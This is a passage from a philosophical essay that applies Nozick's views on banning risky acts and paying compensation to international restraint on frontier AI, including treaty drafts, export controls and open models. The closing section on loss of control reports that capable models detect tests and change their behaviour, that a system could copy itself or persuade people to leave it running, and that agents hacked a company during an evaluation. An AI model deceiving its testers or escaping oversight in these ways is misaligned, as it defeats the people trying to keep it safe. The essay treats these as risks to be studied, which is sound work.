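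But the essay argues that everyone should give up AGI and work on specialised tools instead, so it does not support a dominant party that bans others from building AGI while continuing to build it. It also treats a race for supremacy as part of the danger.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a policy of restriction without payment. They want to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips, stop smuggling and protect the trained parameters of the most capable models from theft. AI companies would screen for malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse to supply known pathogens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect deterrence to restrain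 the great powers, because each would be unwilling to make a bid for dominance that its rivals would disrupt.

The paper models these controls on those for uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Nobody thinks a terrorist group deserves compensation for being unable to buy uranium, and Nozick would let its intended victims stop it without compensating it. Pariah states are harder to judge. A government may be a pariah because of how it treats its neighbours or its own people, but that does not show that every AI project in the country is dangerous. The country's hospitals and businesses may also need computing power for ordinary work.

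Chip export controls raise this problem on a larger scale. They restrict an ingredient of AI development rather than the development itself, somewhat like keeping an epileptic off the road by forbidding anyone to sell him petrol, which he also needs to heat his house. The governments that impose these controls do not compensate the foreign buyers who go without. That is fair if a buyer wanted to build something as reckless as Russian roulette. But a weather service that wanted the same chips for forecasting would not have endangered anyone, and if it has no good substitute, it has a better claim to compensation than the developer the controls were meant to stop. Tracking chips after sale, which Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend, would leave fewer harmless users with a grievance than refusing to sell.

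### Who could still claim compensation

As Nozick found with roulette and the factory, much can depend on how one describes the act. Training a frontier model is a rare and dangerous industrial process, but it is also a way of running a business or defending a country, both of which are normal. His test of disadvantage reduces this problem, but he had not worked out a theory of disadvantage and said he was not completely comfortable using a principle whose details were unfinished.

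What is normal can also change. A driving ban disadvantages Nozick's epileptic because his society depends on cars, but it would have hardly disadvantaged him in 1900. Most states today have never built a frontier model, so a state without one is in a normal position. If most economies come to depend on advanced AI, the same ban on building it will put a state that also cannot buy it at a disadvantage.

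Suppose a ban stops a start-up from training a frontier model. Its investors may lose a fortune, but it can still sell other software or build on models that other companies offer, so, like the factory owner, it has no claim to compensation. It would have a better case if the ban also covered small, safe models and no supplier would let it use a larger one, because it would then lack tools that other software companies routinely use.

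A middle-income state with no serious enemies might want its own model for its schools, tax office and export industries. If it can buy a foreign model that does these jobs, losing the chance to build one is a disappointment, perhaps a serious one, but not a disadvantage in Nozick's sense. That changes if export controls also deny it the chips to run AI and foreign companies will not serve it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that countries with more advanced chips could outcompete the rest economically. If they are right, a state without chips or access may be unable to support itself in the normal way, and the dominant party would then owe it compensation unless the state's own project was reckless.

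The rival great power has the most serious claim to compensation. It would still be very well armed compared with most countries, so one might deny that it was disadvantaged. But Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced AI might let one state undermine another's nuclear deterrent and leave it at the first state's mercy. A country in that position would be disadvantaged in almost any sense of the word.

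The dominant party could still refuse to pay compensation if it showed that the rival's project was as reckless as Russian roulette. If the project was about as safe as the dominant party's own, the dominant party would have no right to stop it on grounds of risk. Nozick lets a dominant agency demand evidence that another agency's methods are safe enough, and Mack reads him as allowing it to inspect those methods and enforce its judgement, provided it pays compensation. Mack adds that the other agency has the same right to inspect the dominant one and lacks only the power to enforce it. A rival great power may be able to enforce that right, and would have little reason to open its laboratories to inspectors unless it could send its own in return.

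## The case that restraint must be agreed and must bind the strongest too

One could hold that all restraint on AI should be mutual, as inspections between great powers would probably have to be. On this view, no state or company may impose a ban on others, even if it compensates them. Those who would have to stop must agree to the limits, and whoever is furthest ahead must accept the same ones.

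### Why not buy the developer's agreement?

Nozick himself raised this objection to his principle. People who forbid a risky activity know in advance whom they are stopping, so they could make that person an offer, which he could refuse. Nozick normally prefers such a negotiation because he knows of no convincing theory of a just price that outsiders could use to decide how two parties should divide the gains from a deal.

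Suppose that abandoning a project would cost its developer $30 billion, and that the extra safety is worth $100 billion to everyone else. Both sides would gain from any price in between, and in an ordinary sale they would negotiate one. Nozick would not allow this negotiation, since he thinks that nobody should profit from merely not endangering others. That limits the payment to $30 billion, the developer's full loss. His principle reduces it further, because it covers only disadvantages. If only $10 billion of the loss counts as a disadvantage, the developer receives $10 billion.

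This explains why the payment should be low, but not why nobody needs the developer's agreement. If the developer were offered $30 billion, it would lose nothing by agreeing, so one could at least say that it had no good reason to refuse. It would refuse $10 billion, so the ban would have to rest entirely on the claim that the project was too dangerous to allow. The developer may well dispute that claim. In a negotiation, it could ask to see the evidence or offer safeguards instead of stopping, whereas a party that imposes a ban relies on its own estimate of the risk.

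Nozick's answer also assumes that the danger is mainly one-way, as when an epileptic driver endangers everyone else on the road. Two states that both train frontier models endanger each other. By his reasoning, neither should profit from stopping, and each owes the other compensation only for the disadvantages this causes. The state that is ahead would give up more, but losing its lead would not leave it worse off than a normal state, so it could claim little extra. If both projects are risky enough to forbid, the result is close to a treaty under which both stop.

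### Choosing which projects may continue

A few pages later, Nozick discusses independents who are each too harmless to forbid but dangerous together. Suppose that people may forbid anything that carries more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and that each of ten AI projects carries an independent chance of 1%. No single project exceeds the limit, but the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe is

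1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

With five projects the chance would be about 4.9%, so five could continue. Nozick denies that even a dominant protective agency may choose the five. It has only the rights its clients held separately, and none of them had a right to choose. A dominant party that stopped its rivals and put itself among the five would be making the choice he rules out.

Nozick suggests that the independents could decide among themselves who may continue, perhaps by allotting a limited number of permits at random and letting people sell them. AI developers could do something similar by treaty. But Nozick also saw that such a deal might fail, because each independent does best if the others cut back and he carries on. He can use up any margin of safety they leave, and if they leave none, he can still ask why his activity should stop rather than someone else's.

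All this applies only to projects that would be tolerable on their own. If a single project is dangerous enough to forbid, the people it endangers may stop it without anyone else's agreement. The argument for a treaty is therefore strongest if the danger comes from the number of projects and the race between them, and weaker if it comes from one reckless laboratory.

### The principle of fairness

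The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested a principle that would deal with people who hold out, which the American philosopher John Rawls called the principle of fairness. When people limit their own freedom as the rules of a just and mutually advantageous scheme require, they have a right to similar restraint from everyone who has benefited from theirs. Accepting the benefits creates this duty, even without a promise. If the members of an AI treaty could enforce the duty, they could hold a non-member to the treaty's limits, because their restraint makes the non-member safer too.

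Nozick rejected the principle in two steps. He first denied Hart's assumption that a duty always gives someone else a right to enforce it. A person who releases others from their duty not to force him to do something does not thereby acquire a duty to do it. Having a duty therefore involves more than others being allowed to force the person to act, and Nozick thinks a duty could exist without any right to enforce it.

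He then denied that the duty arises at all. In his example, your neighbours find a public address system and start a programme of entertainment, with a different adult in charge each day. You sometimes open the window to enjoy the music or laugh at a story. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you need not give up the day, since you might rather have neither the programme nor the duty than have both.

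The principle of fairness could require that each person's benefits exceed the burden of taking part. Nozick replies that you might barely benefit while your neighbours gain far more, yet owe as much work as they do. Or you might prefer a different scheme, with readings from the Talmud instead of philosophy, and joining theirs would make it harder to change. He adds that no one may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Nozick allows that a better version of the principle may exist, but he expects it to be too complicated to justify force, so schemes would still need people's consent.

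His examples involve benefits that people can easily do without, unlike protection from a global catastrophe. A state that enjoyed this protection while building dangerous AI itself could hardly say that it would rather have had neither. It could still say that the others exaggerate the risk, that it has more to gain from AI than they do, or that it wants a different treaty. The last of these is a realistic version of the Talmud objection, because a government that wants the United Nations to set the limits may refuse to strengthen a scheme run by two superpowers.

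Without the principle of fairness, a treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to sign. That state still has the duty it had before the treaty not to endanger others. If its project is dangerous enough, the members may stop it on that ground, though having more signatories does not strengthen their right to do so. They must then compensate the state for any disadvantages the prohibition causes.

### Treaties that would limit every developer

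Researchers have drafted several agreements that would restrain the leading AI powers along with everyone else. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing, but the proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Some would let a joint international laboratory exceed limits that bind everyone else. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose has no such exemption. It would let developers keep building large models until government safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable, and would then require governments to make them pause.

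Scher and colleagues propose the strictest detailed draft agreement, in which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that might last for decades. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar limit and asks how it should end.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | All members, starting with the United States and China | Civilian and military developers in member states, which must include the United States and China | NATO members and China, by assumption |
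| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | Audits above a threshold that safety institutes set; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | A cap on training computation |
| Checks | Inspectors, chip tracking, intelligence services, whistleblowers | Audits, reports from cloud providers, chip tracking, inspections | Not specified; members comply mainly to protect their reputations |
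| For states without frontier AI | Security and supervised AI infrastructure | Shared benefits and trade | Not specified |
| End | No fixed date; a member may leave after 12 months' notice | Not specified | After five years, unless members extend it by two; a member may leave after four months' notice |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations would bind even the strongest countries in practice. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, already took about four times as many. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for such a reduction, since it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their plan. However, countries could go on using their existing models, so the country with the best ones when the treaty took effect would keep some of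 its advantage.

The draft's procedures are also much less equal than its limits. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical staff. Other treaty members could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model using 10²³ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Any surprise inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so either superpower could block one at its own sites. The two would monitor each other with their own intelligence services, but few other countries could do the same.

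States without frontier AI would gain some protection from a dangerous race and could keep developing specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and the clusters would be supervised. The treaty's staff could test members' models, but this would not give other members a right to use them. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage states to join, and imposing economic sanctions if that is not enough. Scholefield and colleagues think benefit-sharing and trade are the most promising incentives. In one plan they review, by Robert Trager and others, states that met international standards would have to restrict trade in AI products with states that did not.

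A treaty could instead give weaker members some power over stronger ones. For example, an international body might gather most of the world's AI chips in a few facilities and let any 30% of its members switch off a project there. A great power could not protect its project by rallying its friends, and no single country could misuse the switch. The body might also share out computing power according to population and need. But the United States, which has far more computing power than any other country, would give up the most and might agree only under pressure. If that pressure included threats to attack its data centres, its signature would be poor evidence that it had consented.

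How an agreement ends also affects who benefits from it. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set out the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and it would end. They mainly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early. Finke recommends that a new organisation spend the first five years working out when development could safely resume. If the members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. This favours countries that want to start building again, because they need only refuse to extend. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the limits continue until the council agrees to relax them, which favours the cautious and perhaps anyone who likes the existing balance of power.

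The two drafts also differ on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would want time to respond if an outsider started building one. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the other draft, a departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, and the remaining members could still use force if it later tried to build superintelligence. Easy withdrawal makes signing less risky, but each member can then rely less on the others' restraint.

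### China and the middle powers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require China's cooperation. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed that development should slow down. China's foreign ministry responded coolly. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) that the ministry's spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive AI development.

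Guo did not say whether China would accept a limit that bound both countries equally. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability". A fairer treaty might meet the objection to who sets the terms, but a government that regards AI as part of its sovereignty may not want to limit it on any terms.

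Later that month the United States announced that the two countries had agreed to start a Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China called dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. These statements are friendlier, but they commit neither side to restraint.

Chinese institutions have said more about who should make the rules. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" that makes countries less willing to cooperate. Its contributors came mostly from Chinese companies and universities, with some from Europe, Brazil, Sri Lanka and elsewhere, so it is evidence of expert opinion, not a promise by any government.

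A system centred on the United Nations would also suit many middle powers, countries with some international influence but much less advanced AI than the United States or China. They have a vote in the General Assembly, but would have none on Scher and colleagues' council unless the two superpowers admitted them. The Assembly has passed resolutions on helping countries develop their AI capacity, and has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. By supporting these, middle powers have endorsed wider access and a say in the rules, but have not committed themselves or anyone else to limits on training. Scher and colleagues expect economically and militarily strong countries to join their agreement only if it serves those countries' interests, and leave further council seats open to negotiation.

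### Holdouts and delay

The main objection to waiting for agreement is that it lets the least cautious government decide how much risk everyone else must bear. A state that knows its signature is essential can also hold out for major concessions. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in late 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. They suggest working up to it in stages, with joint declarations and secure communication channels coming long before any binding limits.

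Delay makes the limits harder to enforce, too. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. A system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take

10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

operations after *t* years. In a little over four years that would fall to 10²², the level below which their draft requires no approval at all. They want to restrict research as well as training in order to slow this down, but research restrictions are harder to verify and intrude on many more people.

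The best reply is that a ban imposed by one country would not solve the problem any faster. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. To gain more time, the United States would have to stop China too, and doing so by force would risk a war. An agreement between the two might last only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, but by then the two countries would be in a strong position to bring in everyone else.

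Scher and colleagues would allow coercion as well as persuasion in this last step. Members could impose sanctions on a state that was trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage its systems, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether or not it had signed the agreement. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which they interpret as allowing action before an attack. The coalition would therefore treat non-members much as Nozick's dominant agency treats independents, except that its own members would have stopped development too. It would also deny non-members advanced chips, without the compensation that Nozick's principle might require.

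Anyone who thinks all restraint must be agreed has to reject this part of the plan and accept that a determined holdout may carry on. A more moderate position is that the strong may restrain others only after accepting the same limits. This no longer requires everyone's consent, but it reduces delay because two countries could begin without waiting for the rest. It is also consistent with Nozick's point that nobody may choose which projects survive, since the enforcers' own projects would face the same limits.

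Holdouts may also have less to gain than the one in Nozick's example, who could expect the others' restraint to keep everyone safe while he carried on. If a single AI system could escape human control and threaten the whole world, a state that kept building AI would destroy its own protection along with everyone else's. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to sign once they understand this, but in September 2026 Beijing was still responding to such warnings by complaining of fear-mongering.

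## The case that no one may forbid it

Some libertarians hold principles that, though not developed with AI in mind, would let a holdout keep building it after everyone else had agreed to stop. Most of these libertarians were responding to Nozick in the first issue of the *Journal of Libertarian Studies* in 1977. They tried to show that a protection agency could not become a state without wronging the people who stayed outside it. If they are right, a dominant party may not forbid independent AI development either, whatever compensation it offers.

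### Whether a risk can justify force

Murray Rothbard's objection is the broadest. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, reprinted in Mises Daily, he held that people may use force only against someone who is committing an overt act of aggression. Any ban on risky AI would violate this rule, because it would stop an activity before it had harmed anyone.

Rothbard thought that if fear of a risk could justify force, nothing would limit the use of force. People commit more crimes and drive more carelessly when drunk, so a government could ban alcohol and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. It could lock up the young men of whichever group had the highest crime rate and compensate them with good food, playgrounds and training in a trade. Rothbard also thought that probabilities could be measured for lotteries and roulette wheels, where similar events happen over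 and over, but hardly anywhere else. The probability of an AI catastrophe certainly can't be measured this way, though the risk may still be large.

Rothbard, following the libertarian writer Williamson Evers, held that each person should bear the risks to his own body and property. He may insure himself or take precautions, but he may not make other people reduce his risks. On this view, someone who feared a neighbour's AI project could secure his own computers but could not have the project shut down.

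Nozick could reply that all self-defence responds to probabilities. A homeowner who shoots an armed burglar does not know whether the gun is real or loaded. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, considers this the best defence available to Nozick, but rejects it. The burglar has begun an attack, even if it might fail. Known robbers who meet for pizza have made a robbery more likely, but they have not begun one, and nobody may use force against them for meeting. Warren would let people defend themselves against aggressive acts, but would not define those acts by how probable the harm is.

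Training a frontier model fits neither example, because the developer is not attacking anyone but is doing something more dangerous than eating pizza. Warren admits in a footnote that his idea of an aggressive act does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments, which are the closest parallels to AI. Anyone who thinks the police may stop a drunk driver before he hits someone has accepted part of Nozick's premise and must say how much risk is too much.

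### The dilemma of forbidding and compensating

Even if some risks justify force, it is unclear why those who use it should owe compensation. Nozick tried to escape the dilemma that people either have a right to forbid an act and owe nothing for doing so, or have no such right and should not forbid it.

In *Whither anarchy?* (1977), the legal scholar Randy Barnett argues that all violations of rights should be prohibited, because "That's what right means." A sale is permissible because the seller has agreed to it, whereas compensation only repairs some of the damage after a wrong. Rothbard gives the example of a man who breaks into a house and smashes the furniture. His willingness to pay for the damage does not mean he was entitled to do it.

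Nozick calls the dilemma "too short", and a right can coherently depend on payment. A tenant may stay in a flat only if he pays the rent, and it would be wrong to tell him that he either has a right to stay and need not pay, or has no right and must leave. But the landlord agreed to those terms, whereas the independent developer has not agreed to be stopped in return for compensation. The reply therefore shows that the right Nozick needs is possible, but not that anyone has it.

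Nozick does not derive the principle of compensation from anything deeper, but his remark about the epileptic driver suggests a reason for it. He asks why a driver who would never have hurt anyone should "bear the full burden of our inability" to know that in advance. On this view, compensation is a way of sharing the burden of everyone's ignorance, not a penalty for wronging the driver. This is a better defence than the analogy with rent, and it applies well to AI, where the ignorance is much greater.

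As Warren points out, Nozick claims that forbidding certain risky acts and compensating the people this disadvantages does not violate rights. Some critics have misread him as claiming that compensation can excuse any violation of rights. Eric Mack told Warren that Barnett had simply assumed that such a prohibition does violate rights. Warren thinks this defence clears Nozick "only on a technicality", because the duty to compensate suggests that something morally questionable has happened. In *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, Varden (2009) also argues that compensation cannot remedy what the agency does to the procedural rights of people who never consented.

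According to Warren, most libertarians who believe in natural rights treat them as absolute within certain bounds. He lists three exceptions that many of them allow:

- a person cannot be asked for consent but would surely give it, as when a doctor treats an unconscious passenger;
- a catastrophe is imminent;
- a small violation prevents a worse one, as when someone cuts across a neighbour's land to escape a murderer.

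Nozick allows risky acts to be banned if the people banned from them are compensated. Warren objects that slight changes in how much risk is acceptable, or how much compensation is enough, will then greatly change what people may do to one another. Rights could become one more item in a calculation of costs and benefits. Warren finds signs of this in Nozick's later work. In 1989 Nozick called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate" and defended some laws it would have ruled out, although in 2001 he said he had never stopped being a libertarian. This is weak evidence against the principle of compensation, because the reason Nozick gave in 1989 was that he had neglected the symbolic value of acting together through government.

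### Rights to a reliable procedure

Nozick's agency claims to enforce its clients' right not to be punished by unreliable methods. Rothbard denies that such procedural rights exist. He argues that a genuine right requires other people only to leave one alone, so Robinson Crusoe could hold it against Friday on their island, whereas a right to a careful trial would require skilled people to conduct one. He refers readers to Barnett for a detailed critique.

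This is not a strong objection, because Nozick's clients demand only that nobody punish them without a reliable trial, and other people can respect that by doing nothing. Nozick himself raises a harder problem, which is what a guilty person could complain of if an unreliable method happened to convict him. If he has no complaint, he has no right that he could transfer to the agency.

Nozick therefore offers a second argument, which does not need procedural rights. If someone knows that doing *A* would violate another person's rights unless condition *C* held, he may not do *A* until he has ascertained that *C* holds, from the best position he could feasibly be in. A man who punishes a real thief on the evidence of tea leaves violates none of the thief's rights, but he acts wrongly because he did not know that the thief was guilty. Anyone who has properly established that the man did this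 may punish him.

In *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, Sanders doubts that a man should be punished for using a poor method if he sincerely and correctly believes that someone has wronged him and punishes them no more than the offence deserves.

If the principle did extend to AI, it would make a ban much easier to defend. *A* would be training a powerful system, and *C* would be that the system will stay under control. The dominant party would only have to show that the developer had not ruled out disaster, not that the project was going to end in one. It would have to meet the same standard for its own models, and might well fail. But the principle would also forbid ordinary driving, since no driver has established that he will not hit anyone. Nozick uses it for punishment, which injures a person and needs a justification every time, whereas most AI development is more like driving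 in this respect.

### Whether the agency would gain a monopoly and keep it

The philosopher John Sanders accepts the principle of compensation for the sake of argument but denies that it leads to a state. Nozick began by saying that a state must announce that it will punish everyone it finds using force without its permission, but his agency is not allowed to do this. It has to let independents settle their own quarrels, and if an independent uses the agency's own procedure, it has to let him punish even its clients. It also does not have to protect everyone, because it owes nothing to an independent whose methods are reliable enough to escape the ban.

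Nozick partly concedes the point about monopoly by loosening his definition and sometimes calling the agency only "a statelike entity". He can reply that it still has a *de facto* monopoly. Sanders's point about rights matters more for AI. Even if Nozick's principle is correct, a dominant party could not claim an exclusive right to build frontier models, and it would owe no model access to a developer whose methods were safe enough to escape the ban.

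Roy Childs, a libertarian writer, went further in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977). He argued that even if a minimal state did arise, the same kind of process could undo it. A new agency copies the state's procedures and lets the state watch its trials. The state cannot call those procedures too risky without condemning its own. The new agency is also cheaper, because it does not have to protect independents. If the state has 1,000 clients who each cost $100 to protect, and spends another $5,000 protecting independents, it must charge $105 where its rival can charge $100. Clients leave, the state stops paying compensation to save money, and more competitors appear, until the state is one agency among many.

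Childs denies Nozick's premise that a dominant agency would stay dominant. Nozick has a good answer to the objection that a new agency could charge less. He says that only people who buy protection against risky private justice owe compensation, since the ban exists for their sake. The new agency's clients must therefore help compensate the independents if they want that protection. Otherwise they are buying a cheaper policy that covers less, and Nozick expects nearly everyone to want the fuller one.

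This answer works less well for AI, because a ban that prevented a runaway AI system would also protect the customers of a company that paid nothing towards compensation. That company could copy the dominant party's safety methods and undercut its prices. However, this assumes that the dominant party would obey Nozick's rules and let a safe competitor operate. Mack warns that an agency with the power to judge its competitors' reliability would probably use that power to its own commercial advantage.

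Warren thinks Nozick's argument fails at every stage if it is meant to show that a minimal state *would* have arisen without violating anyone's rights. People might have bought separate protection services instead of joining general agencies, several agencies might have coexisted, and the ban on risky enforcement violates rights. If Nozick wanted to show only that such a state *could* have arisen, Warren thinks the first two stages succeed and the argument fails at the ban. Rothbard gives historical examples of coexistence. Several kinds of court competed for merchants at the medieval fairs of Champagne, and competing jurists and protection agencies served ancient Ireland for about a thousand years. These cases count against the view that one protector must always win, but they are weaker evidence about AI, where a small lead might grow quickly.

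### The case for open-weight models

An open-weight model has its trained parameters published, so anyone with the hardware can run and change it. A ban on independent frontier development would stop most organisations from making such models. Defenders of open models mainly argue that these models would make the world safer, freer or richer, and rarely appeal to natural rights.

One argument is that open models spread power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that they would prevent a small number of companies from controlling AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose policies that keep advanced AI in few hands, partly because a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone who relies on it, and partly because such policies become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Childs had asked of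 Nozick's monopoly, "What is to check its power?" Open models provide a partial check, because customers who can run a model themselves need not depend on its maker. But running the largest models takes expensive hardware, so publishing models spreads power mostly among those who already have some.

Open models also allow outside scrutiny. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) supports them partly because academic researchers need access to a model's parameters to do rigorous experiments. It adds that start-ups can use open models without depending on a supplier, and that businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data they cannot send to a supplier. The plan comes closest to Rothbard's position in leaving the decision to publish with the developer.

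Nozick's text partly supports the argument from scrutiny. Nozick lets people demand evidence that a method is reliable, but denies that the dominant agency may punish anyone merely for using a method it has not yet approved. By analogy, a dominant party could demand evidence of safety from other developers but could not require them to get a licence from it first. A developer that published its model, data and methods would meet much of this demand, while a dominant party that kept its own secret would not. However, publication does not show that a model is safe, and it allows people to remove the model's safeguards. Giving independent inspectors private access would provide some of the scrutiny without this danger.

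Some supporters of open models also distrust the companies that warn about them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude for espionage. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would wipe out open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models and so might gain from such rules, and Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open ones, but neither company's interests show whether the warning was true.

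### The case for national AI

Governments that want AI under their own control care most about not depending on foreign suppliers. A supplier can raise its prices, change its model or withdraw it, and its own government may order it to do so. In September 2026 an analyst described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for China, a view that many smaller countries share. Model access does little to answer this worry, because these governments would still depend on someone else's model. Childs made the same complaint about Nozick, who forbade people to use other agencies and then offered them "nothing less than the State" as compensation. Warren notes that this is slightly unfair, since Nozick lets independents refuse the agency's protection. But independents who refuse it remain under the ban, as would a country that refused model access.

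Switzerland shows what a modest national project looks like. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose parameters, training data and methods are all public. Its makers presented it as a basis for AI that a country could inspect and control for itself. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common estimate of the computing involved is six operations per parameter per token:

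6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training Apertus took about six times the computation allowed by the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, although the model was well behind the best of its time. A ban at that level would have stopped a public project in a neutral country with no ambition to dominate anyone. Scher and colleagues would reply that the limit has to be low to leave a margin for better training methods.

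Rothbard's principles give governments little help here. He regarded taxation as theft, so he would have denied that a state may build AI with its citizens' money, whatever foreigners do. Most governments also don't accept that no one may forbid AI development, since they expect to regulate companies on their own territory. They claim that no *foreign* power may forbid it. This claim rests on the equality of states, so a company could not use it to defy its own government.

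### When nobody is left to hold liable

The strongest objection to leaving developers alone is that AI could cause a catastrophe. Rothbard's system relies on victims or their agents to pursue wrongdoers after an attack. If an AI system killed most people, there might be no courts, insurers or protection agencies left to pursue the developer, and a developer willing to take that risk would have little to fear from them beforehand.

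One libertarian reply is to allow force when catastrophe is imminent. Warren imagines a Professor Evil who has built a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button, and says that killing a mad scientist to save the world would be acceptable. This exception would help only if someone could recognise the imminent catastrophe in time. The professor knows what his button does, but an AI developer might sincerely expect its next model to be safe, and outsiders might see no sign of danger until it was too late to stop it.

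A better reply is that a monopoly could also do harm that nobody could hold it liable for. Rothbard thought governments' record of massacres showed that tyranny was a far greater danger than a few unreliable protection agencies. If one party controlled all the most capable AI and used it to rule everyone else, its victims would have no court to turn to and no rival strong enough to help them. This is a serious reason not to trust a dominant party that keeps building after it has stopped everyone else. It is a weaker objection to a limit that also binds the dominant party, although whoever enforced the limit would still need watching.

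Others reply that people should defend themselves against dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to prevent its spread. Sanders complained that Nozick had paid too little attention to strong locks and armed guards, which might make clients safe enough without forbidding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend making society more resilient, for example by strengthening its defences against cyberattacks. They doubt that AI will escape human control in the way many researchers fear. Better defences may be enough if they are right, but otherwise those defences would have to hold against a system more capable than the people who designed them, and it might be impossible to recover from a single failure.

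Zuckerberg has since moved some way towards the objection. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter published in July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, but he left that choice to Meta.

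## Which AI risks would justify a prohibition

For Nozick, whether a risk justifies force depends partly on how likely and how bad the harm is, and partly on how it would come about. He used an example about war to explain why the last factor matters.

### Arming and attacking

On the usual view, a country may strike first at a neighbour that is about to attack it, or that has announced that it will attack once its forces are ready. It may not strike merely because the neighbour is growing stronger and might attack one day. Nozick shows that this difference can't be explained only by an attack being less likely in the second case. Suppose neutral experts think there is a 20% chance that the growing neighbour will attack within ten years. Now suppose instead that within a week the neighbour will use a new device that has a 20% chance of conquering the country and otherwise does nothing. The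 country may attack to stop the device but not to stop the neighbour from arming, although the probability is the same.

Once the countdown has begun, the harm requires no further decision by the neighbour, whereas arming leads to conquest only if the neighbour later decides to attack. The neighbour may also be arming for a good reason, such as self-defence. Nozick therefore suggests that nobody may forbid an act that can cause harm only if the person who does it later decides to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step towards that wrong. One can test an act by imagining that the person is firmly resolved never to make the wrong decision, and asking whether the act would still be dangerous.

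Nozick also considered stricter versions. In one, people may forbid only the last wrong decision that leads to the harm. In another, they may intervene only once the person can no longer reverse that decision. Nozick did not choose between them, because they all allow people to join or strengthen a rival protection agency, which was all he needed to show. The choice matters more for AI, where waiting until a decision is irreversible might leave no time to act.

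### Losing control of a system

People lose control of an AI system when it pursues aims they did not intend and they cannot stop it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, stress that such a system could do great harm without being hostile, for example by using up resources that people need while it pursues some other goal. They also think that a system far more capable than humans could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running, so people would have to stop it before it became that capable.

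A running system that may escape control is much like Nozick's device. The harm can follow without any further decision by its developer, so the people at risk may stop it. This holds whether or not the system itself really makes decisions, because its developer set it going and Nozick's test concerns the later decisions of whoever performed the act. Nozick counts a harm as a commander's doing even if soldiers must first obey the commander's orders.

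The case for prohibiting training is less clear, because a developer that has trained a model can still decide not to release it. If a developer would never knowingly release a dangerous model and can reliably tell which models are dangerous, its training runs harm nobody, and others may forbid only the release of dangerous models. If it cannot reliably tell, it might release one by mistake rather than by deciding to do wrong, so the people at risk could forbid the training too.

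Developers cannot currently be confident that testing will reveal whether a model is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues report that the most capable models can often detect tests and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A model can also do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked another company during an evaluation in 2026. The case for forbidding training is therefore fairly strong for models that might deceive their testers or break out of a laboratory. It doesn't extend to smaller models that could do neither, even if a later model built with the same methods might do either.

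### Misuse by the owner or by strangers

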